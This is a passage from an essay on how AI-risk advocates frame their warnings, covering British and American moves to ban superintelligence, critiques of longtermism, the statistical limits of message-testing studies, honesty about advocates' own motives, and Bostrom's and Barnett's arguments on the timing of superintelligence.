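By the end of November, Burnham was warning of a "tipping point". He told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without people, and he promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement. His main principle, in 10 Downing Street's release *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that humans must always keep control of AI. The release attributes his concern to conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and cites a recent cyberattack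 on Britain's welfare department as a reason to protect people at home. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, so its influence is hard to rule out, though the government did not mention it as an influence.

Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, did appeal to future generations that month as he prepared to lead a Commons debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We owe it to future generations to act while we still can." He may have taken the phrase "future generations" from Welsh politics, where the 2015 act has made it familiar, although politicians elsewhere use it about debt and the climate. "While we still can" also implies that the time to act is now.

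American supporters of a ban speak more openly about extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their definition of superintelligence includes AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quotes Sanders calling AI "an existential threat to humanity" and saying that "the future of humanity is at stake". He also blames a handful of "oligarchs", a theme he has used for decades on other subjects.

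Company heads used similar language that week. Dario Amodei warned at a security briefing that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that AI could bring either a renaissance or "upheaval and disarray". Neither man was quoted as saying whether he meant everyone alive or every generation to come, so their words, like the 2023 statement, can be read either way.

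British politicians cite security more often than any other reason for acting on AI, but it doesn't always lead to caution. President Trump treats winning the AI race against China as a national security priority. In September he posted that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a strong and smart president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). An official who hears only that superintelligence is a security threat may conclude that his own country should build it first. To prevent that, an advocate has to add that nobody could control it, whoever builds it.

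About 45 measures on data centres were on American ballots in the November midterm elections, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. These voters worried more about electricity bills and noise than about AI. Politicians can see and respond to these votes, but it would be a mistake to count them as votes against superintelligence.

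### The longtermist label in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding a network of AI advisers in Washington. Some of them worked in congressional offices on fellowships from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit the foundation supported. Critics in the article repeated the complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction, and said the rules these groups favoured would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank the foundation had also funded, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. A similar article in September had described the influence of "doomers" on Sunak's plans.

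The stories connected advocates with effective altruism, and therefore with longtermism, but don't seem to have stopped much government action. Biden signed his order, which required companies to report on their most powerful models, about two weeks after the first American article. Sunak's summit also went ahead. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 on the grounds that such rules hold back innovation.

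The criticism was mostly about money and influence. Congressional staff usually disclose who pays them, and voters may reasonably ask why one foundation funds so many experts on one side of an argument. Advocates would still face that question if they stopped using the word "longtermism".

ControlAI's statement doesn't mention future generations, but the group has still been attacked. *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), from the conservative American site RedState, accuses supporters of the Sanders bill of "AI Doomerism" and of wanting government control of AI. It emphasizes that ControlAI helped write the British bill and advised on the American one, and that the group has received funding from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The "doomer" insult is now aimed more at predictions of catastrophe than at theories about the far future.

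The longtermist label probably did some harm in Washington, but there is little sign that it decided any policy. Congressional staff are best placed to know whether a politician ever refused to meet an advocate because of a funder's reputation. Published stories would miss such refusals, because politicians rarely tell reporters why they declined a meeting.

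## How far can message tests be trusted?

ControlAI's reports cover only the politicians who agreed to meet its staff. Message tests avoid that problem because researchers randomly assign who reads each message. But advocates often use the results to answer questions that the researchers did not test.

### Liking a message and changing your mind

Rethink Priorities asked how much people liked each cause, and the Seismic team asked which messages people found most compelling. Neither checked whether anyone's opinion had changed. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, a study of AI-written messages, notes that viewing a message positively and changing one's attitude often go together, but that improving people's view of a message does not necessarily change their attitudes.

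*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* shows how much a message's ratings and its effects can differ. Early in the Covid pandemic, participants rated many short public health messages, and several scored higher than a control message. The researchers then compared four messages with no message, and all four made people more willing to follow public health guidelines. Across three studies, however, none of the four consistently beat a standard public health message. A message about reciprocity seemed to work at first, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment about two weeks later.

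Researchers disagree about how much to trust people's ratings of how persuasive a message is. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* explains that some studies have found that people who rate a message as persuasive are also more persuaded by it. Critics reply that a correlation among people is weak evidence of which message works better. For example, people who already fear AI might rate every warning highly and also be the readiest to support regulation. Ratings and support would then be correlated across people, even if a warning about jobs got higher ratings than a warning about extinction but won less support.

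Across 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both people's ratings and the actual persuasive effect, the higher-rated message was more persuasive 58% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. But in a newer, long-running randomised study by Ma and colleagues, the vaping-prevention ads that people had rated as more persuasive also left them less susceptible to vaping much later.

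Measured changes in attitude are a better guide than ratings. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The chatbot experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues seem to conflict with this, because the effect on attitudes had almost no correlation with the effect on petition signatures, but they compared only a few strategies. Counting signatures is still the safest test for a campaign that wants them.

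Votes are harder to change than survey answers. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 field experiments, which test real campaigning on real voters, and found that the average effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections was zero. Party loyalty probably explains much of this. Most people have no such loyalty on AI, so warnings about AI could do better. Even so, a survey result is a poor basis for promising a politician votes.

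### What MaxDiff leaves out

Trippenbach and his coauthors had good reasons for using MaxDiff. When people rate messages one at a time, they tend to give most of them high scores, and some people score more generously than others. Making them choose between messages avoids both problems.

It also ranks the messages precisely, because each one appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 people × 15 questions × 4 messages ÷ 18). If a message's score is the percentage of appearances in which people picked it as most compelling, minus the percentage in which they picked it as least compelling, chance would usually move the score by only two or three points.

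But the scores only compare the messages with each other, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a message had no effect. If all 18 messages had made readers less worried about AI, the scores could have been the same. A message's score also depends on which other messages are tested. If the team had added three messages about AI writing bad advertisements, existential risk would probably have scored higher without any change to its own messages.

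*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that MaxDiff resembles real decisions because both require people to set priorities. That is true of a voter deciding which issue matters most, but someone who walks past a poster sees one message and either responds or doesn't. The paper says the test finds the messages with the most potential to mobilise people, but participants had no chance to sign anything. A control group that read nothing about AI and a real petition at the end would have made that claim much stronger.

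Each theme also had only three messages, a problem that recruiting more people would not have solved. Suppose the scores of messages on the same theme have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points. Even with a million respondents, the average scores of two themes would have to differ by about 23 points before we could rule out luck in how the messages were written, at the usual 5% threshold. The gap between jobs and existential risk may well be that wide, but the order of the themes in the middle is much less certain.

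O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, give a broader reason for caution. They reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The better option was usually only slightly more persuasive, by about 0.2 standard deviations. They also estimated the range in which the next study's result would probably fall, and it included results that favored the other option.

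Their review covers how a message is written, and what the message is about may matter more. They also stress that two messages with similar effects may both work well. But an advocate shouldn't treat a win in one test as a general rule.

One remedy is to test many wordings of the same appeal. For *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, researchers had a language model write a slightly different message for each respondent while keeping the content, aim and tone the same, so the result didn't depend on one researcher's choice of words. A test of extinction warnings could easily do the same.

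### Separating the parts of a warning

Rethink's two wordings about AI differed in more than the word "extinction", since only the moderate one promised safety and named a remedy. Warnings about extinction and warnings about jobs differ even more. Most people think the two harms are unequally likely and will come at different times, and one may be much more vivid than the other. If the jobs message does better, any of these differences could be the reason.

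Researchers can separate them with a factorial experiment, which combines every version of one feature with every version of the others. For AI risk, the features could be:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| When the harm comes | Within ten years, or within forty |
| Who is harmed | You and everyone you know, our children and grandchildren, or every generation to come |
| How severe it is | People permanently lose control to AI, or humanity dies out |

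This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 texts. One would warn that AI could kill you and everyone you know within ten years. Another would warn that people could lose control to AI within forty years and that every later generation would have to live under its control. All 12 would give the same probability of catastrophe, propose the same law, name the same source and be about the same length. A control group would read an unrelated text.

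The later date is forty years away because "you and everyone you know" makes little sense if the danger is a century off. The milder harm is permanent because distant generations would lose little from a disaster that humanity recovered from.

Each reader needs to see only one text but helps answer several questions. To find out whether the date matters, researchers compare everyone who read "ten years" with everyone who read "forty years". To find out whose loss matters most to readers, they sort the same people into three groups by whose loss their text described.

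Even this design can't control what readers assume. Someone who reads about "every generation to come" may suppose that the danger is remote, whatever date the text gives. Researchers should therefore also ask participants how likely they think a catastrophe is and how soon it might happen, but only after the main questions, to avoid influencing those answers.

### How many people does a test need?

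Small samples can hide real differences between messages. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the true difference between the messages' effects, in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, 0.05 standard deviations is 2.5 percentage points.

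| True difference (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | About 700 |
| 0.05 | About 6,300 |
| 0.03 | About 17,400 |

About 700 people read each of Rethink's AI wordings, so the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.15 or more. It would probably miss a true difference of 0.05, which would reach statistical significance only if chance pushed the measured difference above 0.10, twice the true size. Statistically significant differences in small tests therefore tend to be overestimates.

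Differences between parties are even harder to detect. About 230 Democrats and 230 Republicans read each wording, so the effect of mentioning extinction would have to differ between the parties by about 0.37 standard deviations to be detectable. Longtermism's poor result in Britain is much more reliable, because its average rating was more than a point below AI safety's and each person rated both.

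Real differences in how well political messages persuade are often tiny. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 of their own ads on more than 500,000 people. In the set of elections where the ads varied most, their true effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, or about 0.03 on the scale used here. Detecting a difference that large between two ads would take about 17,400 people per ad. Opinions on AI are probably less settled than opinions on candidates, so messages about AI may differ more.

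The factorial experiment would need 6,300 readers per group, or 18,900 in all, to detect a difference of 0.05 between messages about any two of the three groups harmed. A control group of the same size would bring the total to 25,200, less than half the number in Vlasceanu and colleagues' climate trial. But Alexander's pitch relies on combining two claims, that the danger is close and that the listener will die. Testing that combination means comparing how much an earlier date strengthens the message about "you and everyone you know" with how much it strengthens the one about "every generation to come". Even with 18,900 readers, the experiment could reliably detect that difference only if it were about 0.1 or more.

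Tests that measure signatures also need many participants. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, only about 3% of the sample signed. If one message gets 3% of readers to sign and another gets 4%, researchers need about 5,300 readers of each to detect the difference reliably. Researchers need fewer participants if they ask about attitudes before and after the message, because each person's first answer accounts for much of the variation in the second. This helps much less when the outcome is a signature, since people can't sign the same petition twice.

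### What happens outside the survey

In most tests, people see a message once and answer questions about it within minutes. AI Impacts, for instance, asked participants for a new estimate as soon as they had read an argument. If a frightening message fades faster than a dull one, it could be more persuasive in the test but less persuasive a month later. The evidence on fading is fairly encouraging. *What's at stake in political messaging?*, an MIT thesis, reports that online message experiments measure lasting changes in attitude, rather than just bringing a topic briefly to mind. Interviewing the same people again after a month would show whether this is also true of warnings about AI, but not whether hearing a warning every week for three years would convince people or make them stop listening.

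Campaigners also have to compete with their opponents' messages. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of experiments on support for policies, concludes that existing studies can't estimate effects in the real world, where people hear competing messages. Evidence that a policy doesn't work reduced support by about as much as evidence that it works increased it. AI Impacts accidentally found something similar when the counterarguments shown under its arguments seemed to cancel them out.

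The message that does best unopposed may be easy to rebut. People warned that AI will take their jobs may also be told that it will create better ones, and people warned of extinction may be told that the speaker is a "doomer". Researchers could test for this by showing half the readers of each message the strongest reply to it, as the Potential Energy Coalition did when it paired its climate messages with a warning about bills.

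Most tests also leave out the messenger. In the microtargeting experiments, researchers removed the advertiser's name and all images so that participants would focus on the text. This allows a cleaner comparison of words, but in real life people know who is talking to them. "You and everyone you know could die" will sound different coming from the head of an AI company than from a bishop or a neighbour.

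There is no simple rule for choosing a messenger. Hewitt and colleagues coded the messenger in each campaign ad, along with its tone, emotion and use of facts, and found at best limited evidence that any of these features predicted success. What worked in the 2018 elections often didn't work in 2020. *Endorsements vs. information*, a study of persuasion during the Covid pandemic, notes that research on celebrity endorsements, official guidance and plain facts has produced mixed results.

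### Who runs the tests?

Many organisations that test messages about AI also have a view on which message should win. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* has two authors from outside Seismic, who work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper argues at length that warnings of extinction don't work, then presents its survey as validating that argument.

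The people who wrote the extinction messages expected them to lose, and even a careful writer may do a better job on the messages she believes in.

Rethink's surveys are less open to this suspicion, because longtermism came last even though Open Philanthropy, which funded the surveys alongside small donors, had spent years funding longtermists. The company Swayable ran the experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, and it employs three of them. Hewitt and colleagues recommend that campaigns spend more than 10% of their media budgets on testing, which is what Swayable sells. But they analysed every experiment in the archive, so no campaign could hide a disappointing result.

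For AI, the simplest safeguard would be to let each side write its own messages. Alexander's supporters could write the warnings about people alive today, longtermists could write the appeals to humanity's future, and Seismic could write the messages about jobs. A research team that favours none of the messages would run the experiment, publish its plan beforehand and report every result.

### Why intuition is no substitute

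Advocates might conclude that they would do better to trust their experience. The evidence on forecasting messages suggests otherwise. After running its surveys, Rethink Priorities asked traders on the prediction site Manifold to bet on six of the results before it published them:

| Question | Traders' favourite | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Do Britons prefer effective giving or AI safety? | Effective giving (72%) | AI safety |
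| Do Britons prefer effective altruism or global catastrophic risk reduction? | Effective altruism (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Do Britons prefer effective giving or pandemic preparedness? | Effective giving (62%) | Pandemic preparedness |
| Would more Britons like to learn about AI safety or pandemic preparedness? | Pandemic preparedness (67%) | AI safety |
| Do Americans prefer the name "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction"? | Global catastrophic risk reduction (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
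| Do Americans prefer the name "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction"? | Existential risk reduction (70%) | Existential risk reduction |

The traders got four of the six questions wrong, even though Rethink had left out any result too close to call. If their percentages had been accurate, they should have got about four right. Six questions are too few to prove much, because accurate traders would do this badly about 9% of the time. Three of the four errors were also the same mistake, since traders overestimated how much Britons like effective altruism and effective giving compared with protection against disasters. But an advocate who made that mistake would have campaigned on the less popular message.

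Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested professionals on a much larger scale. They collected 172 real messages on 21 political issues, including legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), they randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or none, then asked their opinions on the issues. The experiment therefore measured changes in opinion, which Rethink's ratings did not.

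Then 1,524 people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups and 21,247 members of the public predicted how well the messages had worked. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the professionals did no better than the public. Years of experience and expertise in the issue didn't help either.

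The task may have been close to impossible. If the messages differed only slightly in their effects, skill would not have been enough to rank them, and with fewer than 400 answers per message, the measured effects were themselves uncertain. Forecasters can do better on an easier task. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, people forecast how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks. Academics and practitioners forecast the results better than the public, though every group overestimated the effects.

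People with strong opinions on an issue may have particular trouble predicting how messages will affect others. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, climate sceptics, moderates and advocates predicted how news articles would affect readers from each camp, and, as the title indicates, the predictions differed from the results. Advocates who warn about AI have to make the same kind of guess about people who don't share their fears. MacAskill made this point in his reply to Alexander, but it applies equally to his own guess that the public would dislike AI risk and to Alexander's confidence in warnings about death.

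Better testing won't necessarily help the people who warn about AI. Hewitt and colleagues point out that finding a more persuasive ad most helps campaigns that can afford to show it to millions of people. Several political action committees raise money to elect American legislators who oppose regulating AI, and these committees can test messages too.

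## What is lost if advocates lead with a reason that is not their own?

A message test can find the reason that persuades the most people, but an advocate may care about AI for a different reason. Alexander thought that philosophers moved by longtermism should say so, and that advocates talking to anyone else could start with the chance of dying soon. Choosing the simpler of two true reasons isn't lying, but it can mislead people, depending on what the advocate then asks them to support.

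### When a true reason misleads

Nanda did not have this problem because he cared mostly about people alive today, so the short pitch gave his own reason. A longtermist who uses the same pitch is also saying something she believes. Doctors similarly recommend a flu vaccine for the patient's sake without mentioning that it also protects the neighbours. The patient loses nothing, since both reasons support getting the vaccine.

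Concern for people alive today and concern for future generations can favour different policies when a safety measure is hard on the living. By the calculation under Nanda's post, for example, the long pause would do people alive today more harm than good. An advocate who accepts that calculation and still wants the pause wants it for later generations. If she tells her audience only that it will protect them, she misleads them, even if AI could kill them. Some people who favour slowing AI down admit that they would argue for it less forcefully if they didn't care about future people. Supporters need to know that to decide whether they agree.

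An advocate who fears extinction but talks about jobs or children has a bigger gap to explain between her stated reason and her own. Retraining schemes help people who lose their jobs but do nothing about an AI that escapes control, and a ban on superintelligence would leave today's chatbots running. A mother who signs a petition to protect her son could find that she has backed a law that doesn't help him. The advocate has little to explain if she cares about both harms and her law would reduce both. Engagious's script at least mentions catastrophe eventually, so listeners hear what the campaign is about.

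Some advocates decide that their real claim is outside the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public treats as acceptable, so they say something weaker or adjacent and expect the real claim to become acceptable later. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, a forum essay, argues that this is bad strategy because people usually can't predict such shifts well enough to steer them. Campaign professionals barely beat chance at picking persuasive messages, which is some evidence for this.

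Most advocates may rarely have to choose between the reason they believe and the one they think will persuade. Alexander's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares people who want cautious, incremental measures with Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that both sides say what they honestly believe, and that each also thinks its own message is better public relations. They can't both be right about the public relations, at least for the same audience.

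Zabel was uneasy about a different practice, in which recruiters introduced students to effective altruism in general while expecting, with some confidence, that the students would end up working on AI. She thought this left some people surprised and disappointed. She counted honesty as a reason to start with existential risk instead, because newcomers can tell from the name what the work is.

Critics have described the same practice much more harshly. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) treats the vagueness of "doing good" as a tactic. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* summarises Gleiberman's research as showing a public-facing movement and an inward-facing core, and accuses the leaders of using global poverty to recruit people when their real interest was AI.

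Jeff Sebo asks whether effective altruism is "esoteric", meaning that it keeps its ultimate aims in the background. He tentatively answers that it partly is, because people who want to do the most good have to pick nearer aims to work towards (Sebo, 2024). That explains some of the gap between the aims advocates present and their ultimate aims without any intent to deceive. The basic idea of effective altruism is also so broad that two people can accept it and reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they think anyone can influence the distant future. But a recruiter who already knows which conclusion she hopes a student will reach can say so.

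### What critics say the advocates are hiding

The philosopher Émile Torres accuses longtermists of hiding their real views from the public. *Selling "longtermism"* (Torres, 2022) examines a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill considered whether "longtermism" should name the strong or the weak version of the view. MacAskill thought the strong version was probably right, but he gave the name to the weak one because it appealed to the wider public, including policymakers, and would achieve most of what he wanted. Torres concludes that MacAskill chose this definition for marketing reasons.

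That is a fair reading of the post, but it doesn't show deceit. Anyone who accepts the stronger claim must also accept the weaker one, and MacAskill published his reasoning publicly. He would mislead people only if he used their agreement with the weaker claim to justify sacrifices that only the stronger one supports.

A better example from Torres is digital people, conscious beings living in computer simulations. In 2021 MacAskill and his colleague Hilary Greaves estimated that the Milky Way could hold about 10⁴⁵ of them. According to Torres, *What We Owe the Future* mentions digital minds only as possible replacements for human workers. When a Reddit user asked about this, MacAskill replied that the topic was really important but he had run out of space. Torres suspects he feared it would sound too strange, though only MacAskill could confirm that. Whatever his reason, many readers who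 agreed that future generations matter were probably picturing grandchildren, not the simulated people who account for the largest numbers in the longtermist argument.

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, turned to the Center for AI Safety's statement, which Torres says "conceals a secret". The argument depends on three meanings of extinction:

- **Terminal extinction:** our species dies out.
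- **Final extinction:** our species dies out and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction:** our species leaves successors, but they lack something important, such as consciousness.

Torres argues that followers of the ideology behind such statements care only about final and normative extinction, and would welcome a future in which the right kind of digital beings replaced us. Torres also discusses digital successors in *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (2025). Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* similarly calls Yudkowsky and Soares's use of "extinction" a linguistic trick.

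Torres's own example shows why the distinction matters less than it seems. If an AI killed everyone and then made paperclips forever, that would be both terminal and normative extinction, so a person who loves the human species and a person who hopes for digital successors would both want to stop it. Torres also concedes that not every signatory shares the ideology.

Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, another reply to the critics, questions whether TESCREAL, the acronym that Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for seven overlapping movements, is a useful category. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but argues that Ord's and MacAskill's newer versions of longtermism avoid them.

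The allies would disagree about a slow and peaceful replacement of humanity. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander most of its potential, and someone who joined a campaign to keep the human race going might be dismayed to hear it. Bostrom makes a similar point about Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a ban with no end date but seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They have said this publicly, but the title of their book doesn't suggest it.

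Motives also matter because most listeners can't judge the probability of catastrophe for themselves. They have to take an advocate's word for much of it, so they are right to ask about the advocate's interests. Torres quotes the philosopher Simon Knutsson, who thinks some people in the field will say whatever achieves their goals. Torres also suspects that Ord chose one in six as his estimate of existential risk because it was alarming enough to attract money without seeming hopeless. The only evidence Torres offers is that the number is convenient. But people will believe this kind of accusation more readily once they learn that an advocate withheld one thing.

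Advocates can be open about their reasons in one sentence, without explaining population ethics: "I think this could kill us within our lifetimes, and I also care about the generations after us." A commenter under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* suggested that advocates be upfront about both their philosophy and their estimate of the risk, since a listener who accepts even a moderate version of either will take the issue much more seriously.

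### MacAskill's case for promoting goals

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill argued that leading with a reason that is not your own can also fail in practice. He wanted advocates to promote their goals rather than particular means, because the best means may change. For example, people told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one cow. Similarly, campaigners in the 1970s taught environmentalists to oppose nuclear power, which MacAskill considers one of the best clean technologies we have.

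The meat example is close to the AI case because the advocate cares about animals but talks about health. The nuclear campaigners, by contrast, mostly meant what they said. Their mistake was to make a movement loyal to a policy, which supports another piece of MacAskill's advice, to promote the ideas you are least likely to abandon within ten years. For him that was the weak version of longtermism, but he acknowledged that others may be surer that advanced AI is a very big deal and that the world isn't thinking about it enough.

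Nanda, one of those people, replied that he wanted AI risk to be "a broad tent" where people who reject longtermism feel welcome. He worried that someone who accepts the danger could hear it described as an abstract problem about 10³⁰ future people and decide that the work isn't for them. He also doubted that spreading longtermist values would matter much if AI transforms the world within twenty years, unless those values somehow end up in the AI.

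Nanda's reply works well for engineers. Someone who can find a fault in a dangerous model is useful whether she does it for her daughter or for people in the year 30,000. The reply works less well for people who set priorities, such as the head of a foundation, because they have to decide what to do when circumstances change. MacAskill predicted three ways in which supporters who had joined to save their own lives might let longtermists down.

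### If the danger recedes

MacAskill's simplest prediction was that AI progress would slow, the danger would no longer seem close, and these supporters would drift away. The people who had warned them would get a bad reputation.

He was thinking of the ten years after 2022. By the autumn of 2026 the head of Anthropic was asking his own industry to slow down, so nobody has seen how these supporters would react to a lull. Rethink's surveys of effective altruists show that concern about AI can keep growing while agreement with longtermism falls, but the surveys covered years when the danger seemed to be getting closer.

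Only a long delay would remove the reason for concern. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, so a catastrophe in 30 years would still kill most of the people now hearing the warning. But many of them seem likely to lose interest if progress slows, because people care less about distant dangers than close ones. Longtermist recruits might leave too, since some of them came because the work seemed urgent.

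The damage to advocates' reputations depends on what they say now. If ten years pass without a disaster, someone who said "this could happen within ten years, and I'm unsure" can keep much more credibility than someone who named a date.

### Bad futures that nobody dies in

MacAskill also feared that a campaign about death would neglect futures in which everyone survives but AI permanently locks in bad values. He thinks a large share of the future's potential value depends on avoiding this. Another commenter noted that longtermists want to lower the risk permanently, whereas people who care only about the present would settle for a low risk during their own lifetimes. Zabel added that if the wellbeing of digital minds came to matter more than preventing AI from escaping control, people who had joined to prevent extinction would have little reason to switch to that cause.

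This loss seems the most likely of the three, because "you and everyone you know could die" gives people no reason to think about lock-in. But campaigners have also used broader messages. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement and the American bill to ban superintelligence both cover the loss of human control as well as extinction. People alive today would also have to live under a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, so an advocate can warn them about it without appealing to longtermism. People persuaded this way would probably still neglect harm that begins after they are dead.

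### Supporters who want AI sooner

MacAskill's last prediction was that people who think only about the present generation would notice how much AI could do for them. If it might make them immortal, and they thought the risk was small, they would want it developed faster. He said this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, put numbers on the idea by counting only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that goes well would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

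(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any x below about 97%. On these assumptions, even someone who thinks superintelligence has a 90% chance of killing everyone should prefer launching it today to never launching it.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the acceptable risk would fall to about 33%. It would be about 44% if life expectancy still rose to 1,400 years but a person gave each year of life 3% less weight than the one before.

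People could also delay the technology rather than build it now or never. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting while researchers make it safer, he finds that waiting is usually worthwhile if the starting risk is high, though seldom for more than a few years. He favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Many campaigners would welcome a pause at that point, but Yudkowsky and Soares want a much longer ban.

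Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, favours speeding up AI for the sake of people alive today, partly because he thinks any AI able to kill everyone should also be able to cure ageing (*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, 2026). He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by only one point.

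Neither man is the kind of convert MacAskill described. Bostrom invented the concept of existential risk, and he adopted the present-generation view just to see what it implies. Barnett knows the longtermist argument well and rejects it. He also thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, so he would probably favour faster AI whatever he thought of future generations. Their papers show that someone who counts only living people could reason this way, but not that frightened members of the public do. In polls, far more Americans want AI regulated than left alone.

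Ordinary people also want more than extra years of life. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, and said the paper's view might be only one part of a sensible position. The critic still expected people to quote the paper loosely to argue for faster AI development. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as mostly an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

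Longtermism wouldn't reliably prevent this kind of conversion either. Barnett argues that an AI that killed us would probably build its own civilisation and spread through space, so extinction would be a disaster for eight billion people but the universe would still have a future. Google co-founder Larry Page has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. A commenter on Alexander's post wrote that someone who only adds up future happiness should prefer a 1% chance of a glorious galactic civilisation and a 99% chance of extinction to five billion safe years on Earth.

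The danger of turning people into accelerationists seems small among the general public and more serious among those who decide when to launch AGI. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Telling the head of an AI company that he might die therefore invites him to weigh that risk against the chance of living for centuries. Reminding him of his children, and of everyone who never agreed to the gamble, gives him a reason for caution that the prospect of his own longer life doesn't cancel.
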